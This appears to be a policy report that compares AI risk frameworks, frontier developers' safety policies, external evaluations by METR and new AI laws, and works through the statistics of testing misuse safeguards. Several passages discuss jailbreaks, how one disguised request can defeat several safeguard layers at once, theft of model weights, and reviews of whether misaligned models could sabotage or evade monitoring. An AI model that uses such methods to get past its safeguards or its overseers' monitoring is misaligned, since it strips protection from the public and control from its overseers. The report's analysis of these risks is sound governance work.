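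| Finance | Serious computer incidents | Banks to their federal regulator within 36 hours | Wrong answers or bad credit decisions from a system that is running normally |
| Hiring | No general duty to report a faulty tool | Nobody | Wrongful rejections, appeals and failed accommodations |

In health care, the duty to report a failure depends on the legal status of the software. If software regulated as a medical device fails to warn of sepsis and the patient dies, the hospital may have to report it. If the software is exempt from device regulation, reporting is generally voluntary, as it is under the Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance. Even with a regulated device, someone has to suspect the software first, which is hard because the patient was already very ill and a missing alert leaves much less of a trace than a broken pump.

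The 36-hour rule for banks covers events that damage computer systems or information and seriously disrupt the bank's business. A cyberattack that shuts down online banking would qualify. A chatbot that misstates a fee to 5,000 customers probably would not, because the bank's systems would still be working. The bank may still owe those customers money, but the regulator might first hear of the problem from complaints or at the next examination.

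Employers have to report the least. If a company discovers that its video test has rejected every deaf applicant for a year, it can correct the test without telling anyone. New York City's yearly ratios would not reveal the problem because they leave out disability. Federal rules generally require private employers to keep application records for only one year unless someone has filed a charge, so the evidence may be gone by the time anyone asks for it.

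An internal log still has some value, because a court or examiner can demand it. But if ten hospitals each record one strange failure of the same software, each may dismiss it as a fluke. Someone has to combine the logs to notice the pattern.

### Evidence that adoption reduces harm

None of the audits and studies of AI rules described here shows that adopting a framework, passing an audit or holding a certificate reduced harm. NIST offered no such evidence for the AI RMF in 2023. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot know whether New York City's Local Law 144 is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how automated employment tools affect employees, a group that excludes applicants rejected by a hiring tool.

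A convincing study would have to be large. If 5% of uncertified companies had a serious AI incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need reliable counts of incidents, which are hard to get while companies record so many failures only in internal logs. Certified companies might appear worse because they look harder for problems, or better because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate.

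Older kinds of inspection have a mixed record. Lam and colleagues (2018) compared US hospitals accredited by private bodies with those reviewed by state inspectors. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others. For surgery, the rate was 2.4% at both. This suggests that private accreditation offers little benefit over state inspection. It doesn't show that inspection is useless, since both groups were inspected in some form.

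Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) had a better comparison for their study of workplace safety in California, because the state chose some of the firms it inspected at random. Injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected firms, relative to similar firms that inspectors had not visited. The inspectors came from outside the firm, checked physical hazards against specific rules, and could issue fines. An organisation that adopts the AI RMF on its own faces none of these pressures, so the result is better evidence for inspection than for voluntary frameworks.

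## How frontier safety frameworks answer the same questions

Developers of the most capable AI models write their own frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Until recently, these developers also did most of the checking themselves. The AI RMF leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, so a frontier developer's safety framework is the natural place to state it.

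Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

In most of these policies, the developer names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. For example, if a model could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, the developer might have to screen users' requests and protect the model against theft before releasing it. The Generative AI Profile also covers help with biological weapons, but it only suggests safeguards.

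### Three policies, concrete and vague

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

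All three mix promises that an outsider could check with promises that nobody could.

| Developer | Concrete | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | It "broadly expect[s] to lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk |
| OpenAI | A model is at the top risk level for self-improvement if it cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
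| Google DeepMind | Models with dangerous potential for misuse get "Security Level 2+" protection | It involves external parties "where required or appropriate" |

Anyone can check Anthropic's promise about Risk Reports against a calendar. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The lapse was trivial, but it could be identified only because the policy set a deadline.

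### Capability thresholds and tests

Anthropic has four capability thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones.
- Models have enough access and autonomy that their sabotage could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe.
- Models could automate or dramatically speed up research, above all research on AI itself.

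A developer whose models speed up its own work could soon have models much more dangerous than its safeguards are designed to handle. The research threshold, which addresses this risk, has the most exact definition. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

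Doubling the rate is a bigger change than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, or a ninefold gain overall. Two such years in one would bring

9 × 9 = 81

times as much. Anthropic has nevertheless revised the definition twice since February. Readers could take the first wording to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, which would not necessarily double progress, so in April Anthropic excluded that reading. In July it excluded the case in which AI tools help a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing. Both changes are reasonable, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But someone who compares its February and August reports is comparing results against two different lines.

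OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. Its Critical level for self-improvement requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling. But OpenAI's High level applies earlier, when a model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, so the higher Critical threshold doesn't make its policy laxer. The two companies also measure progress differently, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

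Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" and, since April, lower "tracked" levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, the lower levels trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant. This gives Google more time to prepare, though Google decides what "significant" and "proportionate" mean.

None of the three developers commits to a fixed set of tests. Anthropic did at first, but in October 2024 it replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that each model is far enough from the thresholds. It said that fixed tests can miss new risks and that its most accurate tests change often. This concern is reasonable, because almost any test written in 2023 would be far too easy for current models. But two careful teams could now test the same model differently and disagree about whether it has crossed a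 threshold. Waiting to see which team is right would risk a catastrophe, whereas a bank can compare its forecast of defaults with the defaults that follow.

### Safeguards and stolen weights

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways to trick a model past its safeguards. Anthropic does not guarantee that the protections will always be enough, because attackers adapt.

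Anthropic's most testable promise about safeguards is in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bug bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September. The goal has a responsible company, a deadline, a comparison and a pass mark, so it survives by the standard used for the sector profiles.

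Anthropic graded its own work, though, and the comparison doesn't show how many jailbreaks are left. Suppose outsiders find 40, the internal system finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 70. The outsiders caught 20 of the system's 50, or 40%, which suggests that their 40 are also about 40% of all the jailbreaks there are:

40 ÷ 0.4 = 100

Anthropic would have met its goal with about 30 jailbreaks still undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because both groups are likely to find the easy ones first.

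Screening requests doesn't stop someone who has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the thief can run it without any safeguards. RAND, a research institute, has defined five security levels for weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Google's "Level 2+" builds on RAND's second level with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. A security firm could test whether a company meets a level like that. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry once AI can automate research, but at that point it commits itself only to ambitious security research projects. OpenAI describes kinds of controls but does not commit to a RAND level.

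### Who accepts the risk that remains

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the residual risk for each threat, gives an overall assessment, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no maximum acceptable risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

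The procedure is stricter if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the board, must then also approve. The extra approval is worthwhile because the argument is easy to make. If a terrorist could get the same help from any of five models, each developer could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing.

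OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk has a similar gap. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguards sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind (2025) describes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, but Google makes those decisions itself.

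The table puts the five questions to each developer's central promise, which is to keep the risk of catastrophe from its models acceptably low.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Required evidence | Published Risk Reports, with redactions | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk assessments |
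| Test method | Chosen case by case | Chosen case by case | Chosen case by case |
| Pass mark | None for the company's own overall risk | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | Risk that Google finds acceptable |
| Outside checker under the policy | A reviewer, required in some cases, who cannot stop a release | Evaluators, if OpenAI sees a need and it is feasible | Where required or appropriate |

The frontier safety frameworks identify the responsible parties more clearly than most of the sector profiles do, and Anthropic has published far more extensive evidence than the FS AI RMF calls for from a bank. But the central promise is not testable at any of the three companies, because none of them defines a test method.

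### Promises to pause

A promise to stop would matter most if everything else failed, and Anthropic's first policy contained one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable.

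Anthropic made that promise conditional in February 2026. It is one of several commitments that the developers have loosened.

| Date | Before | After | The developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Full tests every three months of model improvements | Every six months | Short deadlines led to rushed tests |
| April 2025, OpenAI | No release of a model above "medium risk" | Release of highly capable models with sufficient safeguards | Safety depends increasingly on safeguards in real use |
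| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked risk | It is not | It does not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Weights protected against all insiders except the most sophisticated ones working for a state | No sophisticated insiders covered | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay only under certain competitive conditions | Careful developers who pause alone may leave careless ones to set the pace |

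OpenAI's change to its release rule is smaller than it looks, and mainly replaces a score with a judgment. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but the rating in OpenAI (2023) applied after safeguards, so a dangerous model could already qualify if its safeguards were good enough. More importantly, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and it would have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

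In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning on persuasion unconvincing. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI, whose earlier framework had described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interest.

Anthropic's reason for dropping the unconditional pause is a serious one. If one of five equally advanced companies stops for a year, the other four go on, and the company that stopped may lose its influence over how the others behave. The current policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the research threshold:

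- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must delay until its own precautions are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

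Neither case covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed the change among the decisions that cast doubt on what kind of company Anthropic is. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying a model. Defenders of the change add that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The critics' best reply is that if the promise depended on competitors all along, Anthropic could have said so in 2023, when employees and lawmakers were deciding how much to trust the promise.

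The developers have tightened some commitments too. Google raised its security level, and Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

A company can also pause without a rule requiring it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy reserves the right to do this but does not specify when a pause must begin or what must happen before it ends. The pause is evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy and cannot use the policy to object when it ends.

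### A study that graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new scientific advances.

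Nearly all the companies lacked numerical risk tolerances, capability thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks. The sector profiles also lack the first two. The study came out before Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest version, so its scores do not apply to the current texts. A framework could also gain points for governance even if the company removed its promise to pause.

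### What METR could see and readers could not

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk. METR (2026) originally concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophe. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples missing from the public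 report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because an argument that models are too weak to do great harm will stop holding as models improve, and the review gave little reason to expect that safeguards would then be enough. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, so readers can follow METR's reasoning in full. However, they can't check whether METR read too much or too little into the withheld examples.

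METR had much more access for its November work on research acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its research threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, that is the difference between a gain of

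9^1.97 ≈ 76

times in a year and the 81 times that would count as a doubling. No one can measure AI progress that precisely. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), there would be about a 46% chance that the true factor was above two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed by July, which is possible even at a factor of two because the definition has other conditions.

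METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence involved.

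Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research would be useful to competitors, and a faster race could be dangerous. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the redactions, since they protect its trade secrets.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current ones. Acting on expectations makes sense because the research behind a new model is finished before anyone can measure it. But Zinner points out that Anthropic does not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects, or when.

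| Claim | What an outside reader can check | What the reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk was low in July | METR's full reasoning | The withheld examples |
| Research had not sped up twofold by July | METR's figure of 1.97 and its disagreement with the public report | The private figures behind it |
| Progress has roughly doubled since | METR's conclusion and its list of redactions | Most of the best evidence |
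| The threshold is met on expected progress | That Anthropic stated this in a securities filing | The forecasts |

The filing has one outside check that the policy lacks, which is that investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a strong reason to make the sentence accurate. But securities law protects people who buy the shares, and a statement can be accurate enough for them while telling the public very little about safety.

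The consequences of meeting the threshold are also unclear. The policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic has determined that it met the threshold, but the day before the filing it stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not. One reading is that the company as a whole has met the threshold but none of its models has. If so, the duty to commission a review may not apply yet.

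### Embedded evaluators

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can also publish independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay. METR had already run a pilot with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta early in the year, which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes.

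When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison for three reasons. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have, and they have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

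The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank examiner can restrict a bank's business, while METR can only publish. Anthropic also decides whether METR comes back. The point about independence is fair as far as the rules go, but METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice this year, which counts against the suspicion that it will write whatever the company wants. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with financial interests in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, but it defines close relationships as family, romance or a shared home, which leaves out friends.

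Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra does not think a more independent evaluator would solve this problem. Without a standard, even an auditor with full access ends up with an informed opinion. METR's opinions are valuable because they are informed, but another evaluator with the same access might reach different ones.

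About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review can establish that a report came out on time and went to the board, but by design it does not assess whether the report was correct.

### What the law adds

A law can require a framework to exist, require the developer to follow it, or require the framework to be adequate. Most of the new laws require the first two.

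California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large models. They must write, publish and comply with a framework on catastrophic risk, explain any material change to it within 30 days, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Commitments that were voluntary are now legally enforceable, but developers still choose what to commit to.

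That gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with laws such as SB 53, and OpenAI did much the same with its Frontier Governance Framework in May. Calvin said Anthropic's compliance document was weaker than its main policy and had no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. If the legal duty applies mainly to the compliance document, Anthropic could break an ambitious promise in its voluntary policy without breaking the law, unless it had also misled the public about it.

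New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's model but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill legislators first passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, the one provision that would have let a court decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough.

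Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The standard the auditors apply will matter more than how often they audit. For example, an auditor will find it almost impossible to show that Google has broken a commitment that applies only "where required or appropriate."

The European Union comes closest to requiring adequacy. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. Signatories write a framework, set criteria in advance for which risks are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. They report to the European Commission on each model and generally have to bring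 in independent evaluators.

| | Must a framework exist? | Must the developer follow it? | Must it be adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Unclear |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, for signatories | Yes | Partly |

In the EU, developers still write the criteria, and the code sets no maximum probability of disaster. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission could therefore reject a developer's criteria as too weak and enforce that decision. It has not yet done so, and the first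 time it tries, it will have to explain what risk would have been acceptable.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants US legislation with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. This would address Anthropic's objection to its own unconditional promise, since a law can bind all competitors at once. The law would also need to define the speed limit, and Anthropic has already had to rewrite its own definition twice.

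## Which sector methods could carry over to frontier models

Most of the promises in frontier safety frameworks would need a method for checking whether developers keep them, as would a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Banks, hospitals and device makers already have such methods for their own systems. Some of these could work for frontier models with little change, but others depend on records of past failures that frontier developers don't have.

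### The Berkeley profile

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has already adapted the AI RMF for companies that build the largest general-purpose models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adds guidance to most of the framework's subcategories. It sets nine high-priority steps as the minimum, including setting limits on unacceptable risk and testing for dangerous capabilities.

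The AI RMF's "joint responsibility" is vague, so they suggest giving each task to whoever has the most information or ability to do it. The developer tests for dangerous capabilities because it has the model and the training data, while a hospital assesses its own use of the model. Within the developer, they suggest the three lines of defence that banks also use: the research team manages risks first, a risk team checks its work and reports to the board, and internal auditors check both.

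The Berkeley profile also puts NIST's strongest sentence, on ceasing development when risk is unacceptable, under Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1. This placement is more useful because someone who reads only the subcategories will find it. Under Map 1.5, a developer sets thresholds to prevent inadequately mitigated risks with a "substantial probability" of severe or catastrophic outcomes. These thresholds should reflect what users and society consider unacceptable, as well as the company's own tolerance. For frontier models, the developer should also consider a margin of safety between the threshold and the worst plausible failure.

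Other advice from Barrett and colleagues is closer to engineering. They recommend that a developer raise the computing power used for training to no more than about three times the previous level before stopping to test the model again, so reaching 100 times the original amount would take at least five steps. They also suggest a direct line to the data centre's operator, who could shut down the hardware in an emergency.

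| | Unacceptable-risk threshold | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Developer | Developer, with outside teams where appropriate | Developer |
| Required evidence | Suggested only | Suggested only | Suggested only |
| Test method | None | Examples, and at least 100 hours of expert time | Compare successive training stages |
| Pass mark | The developer's own | None | About three times |
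| Outside checker | None with power | None with power | None with power |

Because the profile is voluntary, it keeps none of these commitments. The rule on computing power comes closest, because an auditor could check it from training records. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, the Berkeley team called for mandatory standards and regulators with the resources to enforce them. Regulators could then check compliance, but they would still lack thresholds for judging it.

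Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), who all also worked on the profile, tried to make the thresholds more exact in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. For weapons of mass destruction, they draw the line at a model that is substantially more useful than sources such as scientific papers and the internet. They define "substantial" as more than merely detectable. If a developer plans to release a model's weights, which it can never recall, they suggest a limit about halfway to the level of a human expert.

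They also warn against using other companies' models as the only baseline. If each new model adds 10% to the risk from the previous one, every developer can call its own contribution small, but after ten models the risk is 2.6 times as high.

These definitions are better than "severe", but they don't settle how much risk is too much. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) noted at the outset of *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that nobody yet knew which thresholds would be appropriate. Raman and colleagues cite another survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds.

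### Layers of defence from cybersecurity

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes borrowing from computer security. Its main principle is defence in depth, which means never relying on a single layer of protection. The paper's example is a US bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up disabled two more, and only the last prevented a detonation.

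The accident also shows that counting layers can overstate how much protection they give. Four independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 10,000 times. But if one event disables three of them, only the fourth is left to prevent harm. A chatbot might have refusal training, a filter on requests, a filter on answers and a team that monitors accounts. A well-disguised request could get past the first three for the same reason, so a developer should test the layers together as well as separately.

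Ee and colleagues describe three ways to check whether the layers cover the risks:

- by function, as in the AI RMF, which covers the whole organisation but makes it hard to set priorities or see which threats are missing
- by stage of development, which brings safety work forward but can miss tasks that belong to no single stage
- by threat, using a catalogue of attackers' methods, which doesn't cover accidents

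A 2023 paper recommends starting with functions and adding a detailed catalogue of controls. It reports no AI equivalent of NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, which has about 1,000 controls in 20 families. The FS AI RMF has since given banks something similar, but it was not written for companies that train frontier models.

Ee and colleagues recommend limiting public access to a catalogue of threats, because it could help people misuse AI. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the catalogue is complete. Someone with access and no stake in the result would have to check it instead.

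### A control objective for misuse safeguards

Most frontier developers make some version of the promise that their safeguards make serious misuse unlikely. To turn this into a control objective, someone first has to narrow it down. Suppose it covers only requests for help with biological weapons, and a failure is an answer that a specialist would consider useful to an attacker. With invented numbers, the objective could look like this:

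| Part | What the objective specifies |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of safeguards, who can delay a release |
| Evidence | Every test request and answer, the versions of the model and filters, and the graders' decisions |
| Method | Outside testers draw 3,000 requests at random from a pool the developer has never seen, and specialists grade the answers |
| Limit | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests get a useful answer |
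| Checker | An evaluator approved by a regulator, which blocks the release if the test fails |

The number 3,000 comes from a simple calculation. If each request has a chance p of causing a failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is very close to

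p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound is therefore 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A claim of 1 in 100 needs only about 300 trials, but a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000.

Good safeguards can still fail this test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. A fairer plan would use 4,750 trials and allow one failure. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still pass only 5% of the time, but those with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 92% of the time. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because adding trials after a failure until the result is acceptable would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

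The trials also have to be independent. Testers who reword each of 100 requests 30 times have 3,000 prompts. But if the versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the test is worth little more than 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%.

### Why attackers are not random trials

Even a perfect result would apply only to requests like those in the pool, and attackers can keep trying. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one useful answer.

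Real attackers can do better than that because they learn from each refusal, change their approach and share what works. If someone posts a jailbreak online that always succeeds, the same safeguards that passed the test will fail close to 100% of the time against everyone who reads the post. For a determined attacker, what matters is how much skill and time it takes to find such a jailbreak.

A whole attack is a better trial for this purpose. Suppose 20 outside teams each spend 100 hours trying to break the safeguards, and none succeeds. If the teams work independently and are as good as real attackers, the 95% upper bound on a team's chance of success is 14%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 teams with no successes, or 300,000 hours, which is roughly 150 years of one person's full-time work. Automated attackers could do this faster, but 3,000 copies of the same program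 would not be independent, because they would tend to miss the same weaknesses.

The control objective therefore needs more than one limit. The random test could remain as a check on ordinary misuse, and the developer could report the team attacks separately, along with the hours spent and the 14% figure. The objective could also give the developer 48 hours to block any reported jailbreak. An inspector could check that from two timestamps, without estimating how many jailbreaks are left.

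### Amazon's test of weapons uplift

Amazon has made a translation of this kind for a related commitment, which concerns a model's capabilities rather than how well its safeguards work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model gives non-experts "material uplift" in planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, compared with public tools such as internet search.

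The study defined each part of its question before measuring anything. For biology, a non-expert was someone who had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. An attack counted only if it aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. One group of participants planned with the model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

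Amazon's study confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks, although specialists rated some plans in other fields as equivalent to an expert's instructions. Amazon used the findings to decide on safeguards and deployment. Another company could repeat the method, which is much more than most frontier safety frameworks offer. But Amazon's staff and contractors ran the study, and the specialists graded written plans, which may be a poor guide to who could carry one out.

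Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, so a small study can miss uplift that matters. Suppose 50 people plan without a model and 50 with one, and specialists judge five of the first group's plans workable and eight of the second group's. The difference of six percentage points isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from −7 to +19. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers consider comparing the upper end of this interval with the limit on uplift. If the limit were ten points, this study would not show that the model's uplift is below it, and the developer would have to test more people.

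### Objections to borrowing from the sectors

Validation in banking depends on a record of outcomes, and there is no useful record for catastrophes. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be consistent, at the same 95% level, with an annual risk of up to 26%. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had been damaged on earlier flights that landed safely. Feynman argued that the damage was a warning, and that earlier successes did not guarantee safety as long as engineers did not fully understand the damage.

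The best reply is affirmative safety, in which the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable and a lack of evidence counts against release. Wasil and colleagues describe evidence from a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and evidence about the company itself. Some of the evidence about the company is available now. International teams already visit nuclear plants to observe procedures, interview staff and judge whether managers take safety seriously, and a regulator could do the same at an AI company without waiting for an accident.

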